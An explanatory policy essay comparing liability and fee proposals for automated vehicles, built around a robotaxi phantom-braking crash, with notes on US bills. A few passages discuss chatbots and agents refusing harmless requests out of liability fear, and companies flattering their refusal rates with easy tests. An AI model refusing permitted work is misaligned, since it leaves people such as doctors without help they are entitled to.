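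This would remove the uncertainty about what a court will consider careful enough. In the robotaxi crash, the fund would probably pay the driver's $3,000 in medical costs but not the $5,000 in damage to the car.

The effect on caution depends on how the fund charges manufacturers. Suppose it charges them by the number of cars they have on the road, and a company with 10% of the cars prevents $10 million of injuries. The company's bill falls by only $1 million, since its competitors save the other $9 million. If the fund instead charges each company for the injuries its own cars cause, the company saves the whole $10 million.

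Abraham and Rabin recognize that their scheme could make automated cars more expensive just when society should want more of them, and they suggest government subsidies to offset this. A subsidy for each mile driven would address the replacement problem well. The company would receive it however readily its cars brake, so the subsidy would encourage an earlier launch without changing the braking threshold. But a government would have to find the money and estimate how many crashes the cars prevent.

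Jotwell also raises the problem of how the fund would decide whether the vehicle or something else, such as snow or a badly designed road, had caused an injury. Abraham and Rabin's rule avoids arguments about defects, but the parties could still argue about the cause.

### Accepting a fleet that is safe enough

Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, proposed in 2017 that courts treat the design of a fleet's driving software as reasonably safe if testing shows that the fleet is at least twice as safe as conventional vehicles. Manufacturers could then establish that a design is reasonably safe before any crash happens. They would also have to tell buyers the yearly cost of insuring the car, as a warning about the remaining risk. They would still be liable for faulty hardware, programming errors and most hacking.

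The proposal deals with the hindsight problem that worried Marchant and Lindor (2012), because a court would compare the fleet with human drivers rather than with the same fleet after one more adjustment.

The driver who hit the robotaxi could no longer argue that the company had chosen a bad braking threshold. The driver would instead need to prove a programming error, and the company would answer that software can mistake a shadow for an obstacle even when it works as intended.

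A fleet that passes the test has less legal reason to improve. Waymo's rate of injury crashes is already 82% below that of human drivers, so that rate could nearly triple and the fleet would still pass. Disclosing insurance prices, as Geistfeld proposes, would partly address this problem, because buyers would notice if one car cost much more to insure than another. The company buys the insurance for robotaxis, so it would face that price instead of the passengers.

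The test could also be hard for new companies to pass. To show with 95% confidence that its rate of serious crashes was less than half the human rate of 0.21 per million miles, a company would have to drive about 29 million miles without a serious crash. Regulators could instead count minor crashes, which are more frequent, but a system that avoids minor crashes may not be equally good at avoiding deaths.

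### The careful human driver

Courts could also make the company pay when a careful human driver would not have done what the machine did, as under Koopman's proposed duty of care for computer drivers. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act uses careful and competent human drivers as its benchmark for safety, but not for deciding who pays.

*A Liability-Based Regulatory Framework for Vehicle Automation Technology* (2023) presents state liability law as a way out of current regulatory difficulties, including phantom braking. It argues that companies release unsafe features faster than federal officials can investigate them.

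This standard covers both errors, because a careful human neither runs into a cyclist nor brakes hard for a shadow. In the robotaxi crash, the driver could rely on a dashcam video instead of an expert on braking software. If the court assigned the company 30% of the blame, the company would owe the driver $2,400 and bear $1,200 of its own repair bill. Its share would be $3,600 of the $12,000 total, whereas now it might bear nothing.

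However, machines and people are good at different things. A car with lidar may detect a pedestrian in the dark whom a careful human would miss, but a standard based on careful human driving wouldn't require the car to stop. Lawmakers could keep product liability alongside the new duty, so that the pedestrian could still argue that the design was defective. A company with a safe fleet would also have to pay for strange mistakes that no human would make, but the total should be small if its cars rarely crash.

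### Accepting liability to get a permit

Changing Lanes proposes that states give permits only to companies that accept full liability for what happens while their systems are driving. An injured person would then deal with one defendant, and the company could later recover money from a supplier. Because the permit would require the company to accept this liability, it could not use a customer contract to avoid it, as Mercedes does for some claims.

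No jurisdiction has formally adopted this rule. Texas began requiring permits for driverless vehicles in May 2026. Companies must show that they have insurance, a recording device and a plan for dealing with emergency crews, but they don't have to accept liability. Changing Lanes argues that the state's motor vehicle department could add that condition without a new law.

The outcome of the robotaxi crash would depend heavily on what "full liability" means. If the company is liable for whatever a human driver would be liable for, courts could still presume that the driver behind was at fault. If the company pays for every crash that happens while its system is on, the driver behind would collect $8,000, even after tailgating.

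Under the first reading, the rule mostly raises the company's share of crash losses, so it could increase needless braking. It would change little for Waymo, which already accepts liability, and would mainly affect companies that try to pass responsibility to someone else.

Small companies may struggle to insure such a promise, which would favor large ones. Changing Lanes responds that experts in 1993 wrongly expected adaptive cruise control to be uninsurable unless lawmakers limited liability. It adds that insurers should find it easier to price a promise made in advance than an occasional $243 million verdict. But a jury could still award punitive damages against a company that had accepted liability for ordinary ones, which weakens the second argument.

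### Limiting what companies pay

A damage cap lowers the company's share of the worst losses. Suppose a crash does $5 million of harm, a false alarm costs $2,000, and the company would otherwise bear both in full. It does best if the car brakes whenever the chance of a crash exceeds 0.04%. A $1 million cap raises that threshold to 0.2%, so the car brakes much less readily for the hazards that could do the most harm. The cap would correct excessive caution only if the company's share of false-alarm costs were also about a fifth. It wouldn't affect the robotaxi crash, where the losses are far below the cap.

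Preventable hospital injuries rose after five states capped malpractice damages, which is a good reason to be wary of caps. Lawmakers could cap only punitive damages, which would leave victims' compensation intact. The limit that three attorneys general want in the Benavides case would reduce Tesla's total bill from 1.9 times the victims' losses to about 1.3 times.

A no-fault fund could replace lawsuits altogether. Mercatus Center's *When the Trial Lawyers Come for the Robot Cars* uses the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 as its model. Lawsuits had threatened to cause vaccine shortages, so Congress shielded manufacturers and created a fund, financed by a small tax on vaccines, to compensate injured children. The paper proposes letting courts handle driverless-car crashes at first, and creating a similar fund only if excessive lawsuits began to discourage people from adopting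 the cars.

With such a fund, the driver who hit the robotaxi could get medical costs paid quickly. The company would owe nothing extra for that crash, or for one in which its car ran over a cyclist. A flat tax per car wouldn't reward the company for preventing either crash, so regulators would have to supply the incentive. That is harder for driving software than for a vaccine, because the software changes every few weeks. The fund could charge more to companies with worse records, but it would then closely resemble Abraham and Rabin's scheme.

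Brookings' *Products Liability and Driverless Cars* argues that manufacturers don't need broad protection from liability, because existing product liability law already gives them strong reasons to make safe cars. It allows for some narrow protections, such as not holding a carmaker liable for a defect in an automated system that another company installed after the car was sold.

Lawmakers can also offer protection in exchange for information. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would shield AI developers from many civil lawsuits when a professional such as a doctor or lawyer uses their system to serve a client. To qualify, the developer would have to publish how the model works, what it is designed to do and where it tends to fail. The professional would remain responsible to the client, and the developer would lose its protection if it acted recklessly.

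If a developer's model refuses doctors' questions about rare diseases partly because the developer fears being sued over a wrong answer, the act would remove much of that fear and could reduce the refusals. A company can still honestly describe a bad model, and patients can't choose which model their doctor uses. But the doctor arguably can, and has a reason to read the description because the doctor would be liable for a mistake. A robotaxi has no professional between it and the driver of the car behind it, so the act wouldn't help there. A similar law for cars would need a safety standard as well as disclosure.

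### Charging for needless caution

A government could leave crash liability alone and charge companies for false alarms. This is the most direct way to correct the excess, but it gets very little attention. Jotwell suggests something similar, that automated cars might pay fines for each driving error, such as running a red light, instead of for each injury. These fines could also cover unnecessary braking.

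The braking formula gives the right charge. If a company bears a share *a* of crash losses and a share *b* of the false-alarm cost C, the two shares become equal when it pays this for each false alarm:

fee = (a − b)C

With C at $2,000, a company that pays for all crash losses and a quarter of the false-alarm cost should pay a fee of $1,500 per needless stop, which raises its threshold from 0.05% to the efficient 0.2%. If it pays for only half its crash losses, the fee should be $500. If it pays for only a tenth, the formula gives a negative fee, and any positive fee would make a car that already stops too rarely stop even less often.

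Officials would only have to decide whether anything had been there, not whether the stop was reasonable. Even a well-designed car makes many needless stops. At the efficient threshold, 499 of every 500 stops for the least convincing objects are false alarms. The fee should therefore charge for the disruption rather than punish the company. In the robotaxi crash, the company would owe the fee even if no one had hit the car, but the driver behind would need another rule to get compensation.

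The company would hold most of the evidence, so it could avoid the fee by reporting a shadow as a plastic bag. It could also suppress braking, as Uber did with its one-second pause. A regulator would need access to the recordings and would also have to check for missed hazards.

A false-alarm standard, which limits how often a car may brake when there is no hazard, has the same weakness. The federal braking rule already tests for false alarms with a steel plate and parked cars, but a limit based on millions of miles of ordinary driving would be more useful.

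Charging for blocked traffic is easier, because anyone can see a stationary car. If a stalled robotaxi delays 60 people by four minutes each, they lose four hours in total, worth $80 at $20 an hour. If the robotaxi blocked the road for ten minutes, a fee of $8 a minute would cover the cost.

Governments already impose similar charges in other areas. London has charged utility companies up to £2,500 a day for digging up its busiest roads at busy times. Many American cities fine people whose burglar alarms repeatedly summon the police for no reason. California police, who can now cite driverless cars, could cite those that obstruct traffic.

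A fee for standing still could encourage a robotaxi to move when it should wait, such as behind a school bus. Cities could waive the fee when a robotaxi stops for a school bus, emergency vehicle or police officer, and charge a much larger penalty for passing one.

Charging chatbot companies a fee for each refusal seems impractical, because nobody can reliably tell which users had harmless intentions. Publishing refusal rates would be simpler, and customers could then leave an overcautious company. Anthropic already reports how often its new models refuse harmless requests. But a company that picks its own questions can make itself look good, because refusal rates are far lower on an easy test like XSTest than on a hard one like FalseReject.

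An independent tester could use new questions each time so that developers couldn't train their models on them. It should also publish how often each model answers dangerous requests, because a model that answers everything would get a perfect score on a test that only counts refusals.

### The proposals compared

The table shows the likely effect of each rule compared with present American law. These are predictions based on the incentives each rule creates, because governments have hardly tried any of these rules on automated systems.

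| Proposal | Missed hazards | False alarms | Where companies deploy | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damages paid to the state | Fewer | Fewer that end in a crash | Less in risky conditions | From victims' own insurance |
| Manufacturers pay for every injury | Fewer, if charges follow each company's record | Fewer that injure someone | Less, unless subsidized | All bodily injuries |
| Fleet twice as safe as human drivers | Little reason to go beyond the standard | Less pressure toward caution | More, for fleets that pass | Harder to obtain |
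| Careful human driver | Fewer that a human would avoid | Fewer | Little change | Easier to obtain |
| Liability as a permit condition | Fewer | Possibly more | Less, for companies that refuse | Simpler, with one defendant |
| Damage caps | More | Fewer | More | Less for the worst injuries |
| No-fault fund with a flat tax | More, unless regulators prevent it | Less pressure toward caution | More | Quick but limited |
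| Protection in exchange for disclosure | More, unless professionals catch them | Fewer refusals to professionals | More | From the professional |
| Fees for false alarms | More, if the fee is too high | Fewer | Less where stops are frequent | None |

### Bills in Congress and the states

Congress seems to have passed none of these reforms. In August 2026, Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's summary of selected bills, listed only one enacted law, which deals with sexual images published without consent.

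The AI LEAD Act would expand liability. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in September 2025, and PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* lists it as introduced. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies* presents it as a way to hold companies accountable while they continue to innovate.

The *AI LEAD Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, calls AI systems products, which would undercut OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is a service. Its definition also seems broad enough to include driving software. People claiming a defective design would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative existed, but a separate provision would make developers strictly liable for defective and unreasonably dangerous systems. Complying with safety regulations would help a company's defense but wouldn't guarantee success, and companies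 couldn't use contracts to limit their liability unreasonably.

The bill could make false alarms more expensive for carmakers. A court could infer a defect from the kind of incident that defects ordinarily cause, which might include braking hard for no reason. The driver who hit the robotaxi could also seek legal fees and other litigation costs, so an $8,000 claim might be worth bringing.

The bill would probably make chatbots more cautious. It covers financial and reputational harm as well as injuries, so more people could sue over bad answers. A user who lost money after a chatbot refused to help would still have to show that the refusal made the chatbot unsafe, which would usually be difficult.

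Lawmakers put forward several narrower proposals in the autumn of 2026. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). If it passed, agents might refuse to test a company's own network for weaknesses, because an attacker could make the same request. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

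In September, Rozen (2026) reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* that Senate negotiators were also discussing a duty to design AI products to prevent "catastrophic risks". Their draft would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A House draft from June would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The AI LEAD Act, by contrast, would let states keep stronger protections. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

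Two bills to regulate self-driving cars were before Congress in the spring of 2026. Changing Lanes supports federal safety standards for these cars but sees no realistic prospect of a federal law on who pays for their crashes.

Dozens of states allow automated vehicles and rely on their existing liability rules, according to Reason Foundation's *Missouri should not create special liability rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026). In April 2026 a Missouri Senate committee was considering bills that would assign liability for both defects and negligent driving, which resembles Koopman's proposal.

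Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, told the committee that there was no evidence that existing rules were inadequate and that lawmakers should wait for lawsuits to reveal any gaps. Waiting makes sense for deaths and serious injuries, which usually lead to a claim, but it will reveal much less about needless braking, which rarely leads to a lawsuit.
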